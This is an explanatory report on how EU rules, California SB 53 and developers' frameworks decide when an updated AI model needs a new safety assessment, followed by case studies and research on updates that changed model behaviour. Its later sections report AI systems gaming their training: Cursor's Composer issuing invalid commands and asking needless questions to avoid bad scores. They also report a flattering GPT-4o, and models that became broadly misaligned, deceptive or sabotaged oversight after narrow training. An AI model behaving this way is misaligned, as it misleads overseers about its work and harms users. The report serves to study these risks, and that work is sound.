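Google's dispute had begun three weeks earlier, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It published no model card, its equivalent of a system card, until 16 April. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. The first card was short, and critics said it lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul, but Google denied doing so.

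Under the current version of Google's framework, labeling a model "experimental" would not be enough to postpone the assessment. A full assessment comes before the first external deployment, except for low-risk deployments, such as those to a small group of trusted testers. A model open to the public does not appear to qualify for that exception. The framework would not settle the complaint about the late card, because it sets no deadline for publishing test results. Google commits only to "aim to share" information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Google could therefore complete every test on time and still publish the results three weeks late without violating its framework.

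The argument over GPT-4.1 would go differently in autumn 2026, at least at OpenAI. In October, OpenAI published safety documents even for GPT-6.1 Terra and the updated Sol and Luna, although an update to a two-week-old model is not obviously a "frontier model release" or a "major deployment". Because the framework did not clearly require this much, OpenAI could go back to publishing less without changing it.

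## When an updated model counts as substantially modified

The European Union treats an updated frontier model as the same model, and its developer must keep the assessment current for as long as the model is on the market. California instead requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Each large developer decides for itself what that term means.

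Under both sets of rules, whether an updated model counts as substantially modified depends a lot on which older version the developer compares it with. If a model improves slightly every week, comparing it with the previous week's version will never show a large difference.

### In the EU, an update is still the same model

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

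It is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, because developers compress models, merge their weights and train small models on the outputs of large ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore define a model's lifecycle broadly. It starts with the large pre-training run that builds the model's general abilities and includes everything the same company does to the model afterwards, even if the model is already on sale.

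Under this definition, the coding assistant counts as the same model all year, despite March's post-training, April's training on user reactions and May's new tool. Google's framework uses nearly the same threshold.

The draft guidelines were stricter than the final text. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two, the draft could have treated a company's changes to its own model, such as fine-tuning, as creating a new model. The post-training in March might then have brought a complete new set of duties.

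The final version spares developers that, but they also can't escape existing duties by giving an update a new name. The Commission expects them to keep a model's documentation up to date and to assess its risks continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

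Another company that modifies the model may take on a developer's duties itself, particularly if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A bank that fine-tuned the coding assistant on its own software would use far less than that.

### What makes a new EU assessment due

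The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the independent experts who led the drafting, divide the work into quick tests and full assessments.

Developers run the quick tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, access for more users, a larger reasoning budget or a new tool. Developers must describe and justify their trigger points in their frameworks. If a quick test gives a worrying result, the developer tests more widely or does a full assessment.

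In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It must do this before the model first goes on the market and whenever its Model Report needs an update. In that report, the developer explains to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, why it considers the model's risks acceptable.

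A Model Report needs an update if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives several examples of such grounds:

- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through post-training, new tools or more computing power for reasoning (affordances are the things a model's surroundings allow it to do);
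- people use the model in a materially different way, or companies have built it into different products;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- one of the conditions that the developer itself listed in the report, as reasons to reconsider, has come about.

A developer that changes the model on purpose must finish the full assessment and the new report before customers get the change. It may reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

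A developer must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if it will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks are already acceptable.

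These rules cover more changes than Google's two-part test, because a change in propensities or tools can be enough. But the developer still decides whether a change is material, and it has an interest in the answer. The AI Office can question that decision when it receives a report, but if the developer decides a change is immaterial, the Office may not receive a report until the six-month one.

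### California lets developers write the definition

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

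The legislature did not define "substantially modified". Instead, it requires every large developer to describe in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is large enough to need a report. An earlier California law uses a similar phrase. According to CalMatters, that law requires developers to publish information about training data before they release a generative AI system or a "substantial modification" to one.

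A developer's own definition has some legal force. The law requires a large developer to comply with its framework and forbids materially false statements about its compliance, with civil penalties for violations. A developer that wants to loosen its definition must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. These rules work well for a definition like "any version that scores five points higher than the last one we assessed", because a court could determine whether the developer followed it. A violation would be very hard to prove if the definition were "any version that we consider significantly different".

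Another gap is that the report only has to summarise assessments the developer carried out under its framework. If the framework does not require an assessment of an update, the developer can publish a report on time that contains very little.

Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries, which are not public, are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes in writing. This duty doesn't depend on how much a model has changed, so a company can't avoid it by improving an internal model in small steps.

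Each year from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not have to review the term "substantially modified".

### How the duties look as company rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, so both documents apply.

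On updates, OpenAI follows the Code closely but softens it in several places.

| Rule | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests | Developer runs them at trigger points that it describes and justifies | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model |
| Six-month deadline | Developer provides an updated report unless an exemption applies | OpenAI determines whether to update the report |
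| Exemption for an unchanged model | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
| Exemption for an imminent successor | Developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month |

The exemption for an unchanged model matters most, because OpenAI's text would let the company skip the six-month report after an update that made the model refuse less often without making it more capable, while the Code would still require the report. OpenAI's separate rule for cases in which the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined" could still apply to such an update. The public document is also only a summary for EU purposes, so the version the AI Office receives may be stricter.

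OpenAI's document gives no criterion for when a model becomes "substantially modified" under SB 53. OpenAI treats its Model Report as equivalent to California's transparency report, so it could point to its conditions for updating a Model Report, but it limits those conditions to models subject to the EU AI Act. Its list of occasions for quick tests comes closer because it includes the release of an updated model, but it doesn't specify how large a change has to be before a report is due.

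METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer that wants to follow the Code and SB 53, shows that a company could be more specific. During development, the developer runs quick tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, before it gives the model new tools, before more of its teams get access, and before it uses the model for significant internal operations. It runs a full assessment after any material change in capabilities, propensities, configuration or affordances, and also every six months for its most capable models, subject to the Code's exemptions.

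Under these rules, the coding assistant's March post-training and April reinforcement learning would each require a quick test, and May's command tool would need one before anyone switched it on. METR does not recommend the template and says it does not believe these rules would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The template is still a useful illustration because someone with access to the company's records could check whether a test followed each event.

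### The baseline problem

Suppose a developer scores every version of its model on a capability index and runs a full assessment whenever the score rises by at least 5 points. It releases an update every week, and each adds 2 points.

If the developer compares each version with the one before it, the difference is always 2 points, so no assessment takes place. After 20 weeks, the model is 40 points above the last version the developer assessed, even though the developer has followed the rule.

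Now suppose the developer compares each version with the assessed baseline. The gap is 2 points after the first update, 4 after the second and 6 after the third, so the third update triggers a full assessment. That version becomes the new baseline, and the next full assessment comes three updates later. If the developer tests before release, users never receive a version that scores more than 4 points above the last one that passed a full assessment.

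A six-month rule on its own acts after about 26 updates, when the model has gained 52 points.

| Rule | Full assessments in 26 weeks | Gain by the first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points above the previous version | 0 | No assessment takes place |
| 5 points above the assessed baseline | 8 | 6 points |
| Every six months | 1 | 52 points |

If each update adds *d* points and the trigger is a gain of *t* points, a model meets the trigger against the previous version only when *d* is at least *t*, but it meets the trigger against the baseline after *t*/*d* updates, rounded up to a whole number.

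The size of each update therefore matters as much as the speed of progress. If a developer gained the same 2 points a week but released a new version every seven weeks, each version would gain 14 points, and even the weak rule would require an assessment. The same developer would avoid every assessment, perhaps unintentionally, by releasing weekly.

Measurement error makes comparisons between neighbouring versions even less useful. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.1, so a weekly gain of 2 points is hard to distinguish from chance. A true gap of 6 points from the baseline is easier to detect, but the measured gap would still fall below the 5-point trigger about one time in three. Lowering the trigger to 3 points would cut the chance of missing that gap to about 8 per cent, but the developer would then carry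 out more assessments early.

Google, Anthropic and the EU Code all use a fixed baseline. Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, and Anthropic's rule for earlier reports refers to all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. The EU Code's exemption for unchanged models counts changes since the developer last sent the AI Office a report. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI looks for unexpected jumps in capability, but the framework doesn't name the version to compare an update with. SB 53 refers to a modified version of "an existing frontier model", which includes last week's version. A Californian developer could set a fixed baseline by naming the assessed version in its own definition of a substantial modification.

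Under both laws, the computing power used for small updates counts toward a model's total. The Commission expects developers to track a model's training compute over its whole lifecycle, and California's limit of 10²⁶ operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Enough small updates would push a model just below either limit over it. But these totals only determine whether the law covers a model. Once a model is covered, further compute does not by itself require a new assessment.

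Only a full assessment should reset the baseline. Otherwise, a quick test could move it by accident. Suppose the developer runs a short set of benchmarks on the second update, finds nothing alarming and records that version as assessed. The gap from the baseline returns to zero, and the developer could repeat this every two weeks without ever doing a full assessment.

This rule would require eight full assessments in half a year, or one every three weeks. That would be a heavy load, given that Anthropic gave up a three-month interval as too short. A developer could release updates less often, reuse the parts of the last assessment that still hold, or, if it can show that a larger unassessed gain would still be safe, choose a larger trigger.

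### Comparing a new version with one already judged safe

Most updates are too small to justify months of laboratory trials, so developers often begin with a relative capability assessment. They compare the new model with one whose risks they have already accepted and infer whether the new model is acceptable too. OpenAI made an informal argument of this kind when it defended GPT-4.1 by saying that the model did not surpass o3.

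The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body on its members' practices, describes two ways to infer a new model's safety from an older model's. If the older model was safe without safeguards, a new model that is less capable in every area should be safe too. If the older model was safe only because of particular safeguards, a new model of similar capability should be safe with the same safeguards.

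To compare the two models, the developer picks benchmarks that track broader ability and still leave room for improvement, and runs both models with the same prompts and tools. It checks that the test questions did not appear in the training data. It also has to find out why a score is low, because a low score is evidence of limited capability only if the model lacked the knowledge, not if it refused the question or underperformed on purpose.

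The EU Code has a formal version, and a model that passes gets lighter duties. The text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the chapter. For a new model to count as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to some risk, three conditions must hold:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to that risk, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
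- the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The reference model must either have passed a full assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. There must also be no other reason to doubt its safety.

On a strict reading, this prevents the accidental reset, because a model that passed only the quick comparison has not completed a full assessment and so cannot become the reference for the next one. On a looser reading, a developer might claim that a version with a few new benchmark scores and a lot of reused analysis has been fully assessed, since it need not repeat parts of an old assessment that still fit. If each version then served as the reference for the next, a series of gains that each looked minor could add up to a large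 one.

The comparison also stops working near a capability threshold. Suppose the danger level corresponds to 100 points on some test, with a margin of error of 4 points. The developer has little to worry about if the accepted model scores 60 and the new one 63, but if they score 96 and 99, the new model may already have crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that small benchmark gains near a threshold can correspond to meaningful progress towards it.

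A model may also become more dangerous without scoring higher on the old benchmarks if it gains an ability they don't measure, such as operating a computer or reasoning for much longer. Domain experts then have to judge whether the new ability removes an obstacle for an attacker. The ability to help with laboratory work might deserve a thorough assessment even if the model's scores are unremarkable, whereas a longer context window might need no extra tests.

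Some developers have tried to extend the method to updates during training. They fully test one snapshot, then use automated measurements to check that later changes stay within acceptable bounds. This is very close to what a developer with weekly updates would need, but in April 2025 the Forum judged such techniques "not yet reliable".

A relative assessment depends on the reference model, so if someone discovers that the reference was less safe than it seemed, the developer can no longer use it to justify any of the models that relied on it. The Code then gives the developer six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped. The newer models can apparently stay on sale in the meantime, unless another rule requires the developer to act sooner.

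### The same weights with new tools

The coding assistant's weights stay the same in May, so whether its new command tool counts as a modification depends on what one thinks is being modified.

Under the EU Code the answer is fairly clear, because Samwald and colleagues list access to additional tools among the changes that can undermine a safety justification. The developer must then check what it assumed in January. Full assessments must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use, including any that the developer plans or is considering. If the testers in January already gave the assistant a command line, the justification may still hold. If they tested only its written suggestions, and the developer accepted the risk because the assistant could not carry out an attack, the tool added in May removes that reason, and the developer must complete a new full assessment before release.

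SB 53 is harder to apply. Its rule for counting training compute includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which suggests changes to the model itself. But the law also defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", and adding a command tool arguably modifies a system. A developer's framework can settle the question either way, and a company may have reason to prefer the narrower reading, which counts only changes to the model itself.

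Counting a model as substantially modified only when its weights change is a poor rule for safety, because a new tool can matter as much as new weights. But repeating every test for every new tool would be excessive. A calendar tool does very little to help someone make a pathogen, so a developer that adds one can keep its biological assessment and reassess only the risks that the tool could plausibly affect.

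### Weaker refusals and the same capabilities

The April training weakened the assistant's refusals but did not change its capabilities, so it did not move the assistant any further from the January baseline on a capability index. Even with a well-chosen baseline, the index does not measure this kind of change.

The EU Code covers this case in principle because it lists propensities as well as capabilities. If the developer's justification relied on refusals, a large drop in refusals materially undermines that justification. The assistant would also fail the comparison for "similarly safe or safer" models, which allows no known difference in propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

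The word "known" weakens that protection. The comparison requires capability benchmarks but no refusal benchmark. A developer that never measured the April version's refusals would not know of any difference and could pass the assistant in good faith. Trigger points for quick tests have the same weakness if the tests measure only capability.

The remedy requires fewer resources than a biology trial. A developer can send every new version the same dangerous requests that it sent the assessed baseline and compare the refusal rates. It needs a separate limit for the difference in refusal rates, because if it averaged refusals into the capability index, a version that refused less but also wrote worse code might appear unchanged.

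If filters outside the model still block the requests it used to refuse, the developer mainly needs to check that they remain reliable when more of those requests get past the model. If refusals were the main safeguard, the developer should delay the release.

### One model that becomes a million

If the coding assistant learned separately from each of a million users, there would soon be a million different versions of it. They would still count as one model under the European Commission's definition, as long as the developer or someone acting on its behalf carried out the learning, and the developer would remain responsible for all of them. If a user trained a copy on their own hardware, the user would count as another actor modifying the model, but almost no individual could reach the threshold of a third of the original compute.

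The Code's glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives "model" two meanings. For risk assessment, it covers all the versions that together constitute the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, variants of these with few or no safeguards, and the widely used ones. For comparisons, it means a single version, so a developer who wanted to show by comparison that every copy was similarly safe would have to compare each copy separately.

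An average score over all users would be misleading, because it could be the same as in January even if one copy in a thousand, or 1,000 copies in total, had drifted past the developer's limit. If the developer tested 1,000 copies at random, it would have a 37 per cent chance of missing every drifted copy. It would need to test about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and it would still have to find the others.

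Random sampling also works better for detecting accidental drift than deliberate misuse. A user could try to teach their copy of the assistant to be more dangerous, and a random sample could miss that copy, the one that most needs testing. The developer could instead run a quick test on every copy at regular intervals, or limit how far any copy may move from the shared version.

SB 53 seems even less suited to this case. If each copy could become a "substantially modified version", a developer might have to publish a new report whenever one user's assistant learned enough. No sensible framework would define the term that way. A framework could instead count only changes to the shared version, but its definition would then exclude everything the copies learned. The AI Act has a rule for learning systems whose provider has determined the changes in advance, but it applies to high-risk AI systems,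 not general-purpose models.

### Judgement or fixed limits

Developers have good reasons to want to decide case by case whether a change is substantial. A capability index weights a gain in translation the same as an equal gain in hacking, and no list of numerical thresholds will cover every new tool.

Numerical limits also become outdated, and the EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations may too. The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the limit within a few years.

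The case for fixed limits is that developers judge whether a model has been substantially modified when they have a product ready to sell, and that a developer that underestimates a model, as OpenAI has done, may also underestimate how much an update has changed it. If the limit is published, regulators can check whether an update has reached it, and an employee who wants to delay a release only has to show that it has.

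I find the argument for fixed limits stronger for the quick tests, because they are easy enough to run on every update and a false alarm does little harm. A developer could commit to comparing each update's capabilities and refusals with those of the last fully assessed version, and to publishing the differences that would lead to a full assessment. Experts could still call for one earlier, for instance when an update adds an unusual tool, but they should not be able to postpone one that the limit requires. The Frontier Model Forum's report suggests that the industry can do this, since many developers may already set in advance the gains or intervals that lead to a more comprehensive assessment.

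The gain a developer can allow between full assessments depends on how far the model is from a capability threshold. Suppose a full assessment places the model 30 points below the threshold, and the developer wants to keep 10 points in reserve for errors. It can then allow a gain of 20 points before the next full assessment. If the model gains 2 points a week, that assessment comes after ten weeks instead of three. If the assessment confirms the gain, only the reserve is left, and the developer would have to put the stronger safeguards in place before releasing the next update. Nobody can measure the distance to a threshold this precisely, but making even a rough estimate would require the developer to explain why its limit was safe.

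## How small updates have changed model behaviour

Limiting how much a model may change between full assessments is only worthwhile if small updates change models in ways that matter, and several have. The best evidence comes from developers' own accounts of updates that went wrong, often after passing the developer's tests. All of these updates changed how a product behaved, though none is known to have given a model a dangerous new ability.

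### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company saw this as a possible danger to users' mental health as well as an annoyance.

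The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One change added a reward to the reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 90 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.95 to 0.81. If it counts for only 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.80, and training starts to push the model towards flattery even if nobody meant to reward it.

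OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results of its standard evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, were generally good. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and decided to launch the model.

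A weekend of real use showed that the testers had been right. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, and the rollback took about a day. In its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI had published the current version of its Preparedness Framework only ten days before the update. A more flattering GPT-4o crossed none of the framework's capability thresholds, so there was no obvious reason under it for a full assessment. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability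 as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

### A reward that spread goblins

OpenAI's next public case was less serious, but it shows more about how training spreads a behaviour. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. One option, "Nerdy", was meant to be playful, and the reward used to train it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

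The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, roughly 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. But OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with or without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only when the prompt was present.

Later training probably spread the habit further. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for the next round of training. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so training on them made the model mention goblins more often. OpenAI found many such answers in the training data for GPT-5.5, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

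No test score fell when this happened. OpenAI first looked into it in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include goblins in a check of verbal tics. Use of the word had risen by 175 per cent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time. The company found the connection to the Nerdy personality only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress it.

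Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. If a model began to mislead people more readily, no single word would reveal the change. The case also shows why a developer may be unable to fix a fault at its source immediately, because the next model can be in training before anyone has found the cause in the current one.

### The same weights behaving differently

xAI's chatbot Grok changed its behaviour far more abruptly in 2025, and xAI blamed the instructions around the model. In the early hours of 14 May, someone altered the system prompt, and Grok started bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised, as it had with a similar incident in February, The Decoder (2025) reported. Whoever made the change had got round the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and set up a team to watch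 for such incidents around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that a code update late on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to match the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts. xAI noticed the problem the next morning and identified the responsible lines through ablation (removing parts of a system to see which one causes an effect). The update had been live for 16 hours when the company disabled the chatbot.

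It is not certain which instructions caused the behaviour. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points to a different line, added the previous weekend, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July. On either account, a few sentences of instructions were enough to change Grok's behaviour. xAI's statement does not mention any test that the update had passed. If xAI's explanation is right, reviewing edits to the prompt might not have helped, because the old instructions arrived with a change to the code.

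Anthropic's models have changed without new weights or new instructions. In August and September 2025, three faults in the company's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load.
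- A faulty server setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that had no place in the answer, so an English reply might contain a word of Thai.
- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. An older workaround had hidden it, and Anthropic exposed it by removing the workaround in the belief that it had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had tried changes on small groups of users first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Users noticed the faults in early August, but until late in the month their complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual ones. Routing was "sticky", so someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests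 sent there too, while other people using the same model saw nothing wrong.

Anthropic reported that the faults lowered the quality of Claude's responses, and did not suggest that they had made Claude more willing to do harm. The faults are still relevant to safety testing because they changed the probabilities of different answers for some users, even though the snapshot's weights were exactly those that Anthropic had assessed.

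The company had a similar experience with Claude Code, its programming tool, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It also added a system prompt instruction limiting text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

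The line about length is the most instructive of the three because Anthropic tested it carefully, for several weeks, and found no decline on the evaluations it used. It ran a broader set only after users complained, and one of those evaluations showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic removed the line and promised to run a broad suite of tests on every future change to the system prompt.

### A new coding model every five hours

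Cursor can replace its Composer coding model as often as every five hours, so it cannot spend several weeks testing each version. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the cycle, which is similar to the imaginary coding assistant's training in April but much faster. Each round uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from users' work with the current version. Cursor releases the new version if its test suites show no significant regressions. At its fastest, Cursor could release about 235 versions in the seven weeks that ordinary ChatGPT took to move from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2.

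The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best when the feedback is on the version the developer is training. Feedback on an older version makes it easier to push a behaviour too far. In a comparison between groups of users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent.

Composer also learned to cheat. Models trained this way often earn a high reward without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn it a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting these commands as failures.

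In a subtler hack, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is often the right thing to do, so any single question looked sensible. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. Without that change, the rate would have dropped sharply. Jackson and colleagues give no dates for either fault, so it is unclear how many versions had them.

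Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when it fails to do their work, and each attempted hack becomes "a bug report". This is persuasive for broken commands, but user feedback works less well for faults that users enjoy, as OpenAI found when people liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. Someone who wants malware will not complain if a coding model stops refusing to write it. Jackson and colleagues mention tests for regressions, but no test of refusals.

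### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of what caused the changes in these deployed models, but in experiments researchers can change one thing and measure the effect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several thousand programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Pacchiardi and colleagues group it with the goblins because in both cases training that altered one tendency also altered others that seemed unrelated.

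Researchers at OpenAI soon found that other training data could cause the same misalignment as insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They used GPT-4o to help write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, then trained a separate copy of the model on each set. They tested the copies with 44 prompts on other subjects and counted only answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

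Training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of the fields tested made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, even though they are harder to spot by reading the training data.

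Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by training o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only scores and had no malicious text to imitate, but it still became misaligned in many of the fields. A developer's faulty reward could in principle cause the same misalignment.

The researchers attribute this to what they call persona features. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of components, and compared the activity before and after training. One component, which they associate with a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. On this view, the model learned about villains from its original training text, and further training on a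 narrow set of bad answers makes it more likely to act like a villain in general.

Results with more realistic data are milder. When Wang and colleagues trained models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the training also made the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Reward hacking on real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment, but it increased deception and attempts to sabotage oversight.

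In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models whose weights are public. They searched a million web documents for the sources of the harmful personas and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on the same content rewritten as synthetic pairs of instructions and answers did.

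This is reassuring about occasional villains in ordinary text, but less so about post-training, which typically uses pairs of this sort. In its account of how it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI mentions training on ideal responses from people or existing models. A developer would still have to let through a substantial number of bad answers to produce the effect, since in Wang and colleagues' experiments it depended on the fraction of the data that was wrong.

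Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a misaligned model's answers are much worse on some questions than on others, so a short test could easily miss the misalignment. They could partly predict the pattern from the original model's internal activity before the narrow training. If this result holds up, a developer could use it to choose which questions to ask after an update.

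### Agents that change themselves

Betley and colleagues deliberately used bad training data, as did much of the fine-tuning research from 2023 and 2024 that first raised this concern. When a system learns from its own work, nobody chooses the data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would become less safe just by trying to improve, by changing their weights, memory, tools or the order in which they carried out a task.

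To study changes to the weights, the researchers tested models that had trained themselves. Four models with 7 or 14 billion parameters had been trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming problems and learns by solving them. All four scored lower on safety tests afterwards, although nothing in the training material was explicitly harmful. The researchers then repeated the training on two of the smaller models and measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, so comparing neighbouring versions would have shown little change. An agent for operating computers, trained by a different method, lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and began to click on phishing links it had previously avoided.

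Memory had a larger effect, without any change to the weights. The researchers gave an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, three rounds of ordinary software problems and let it write down strategies that had worked. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4 per cent with its notes available. The share of requests that led to working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, which was less than half of the requests it did not refuse.

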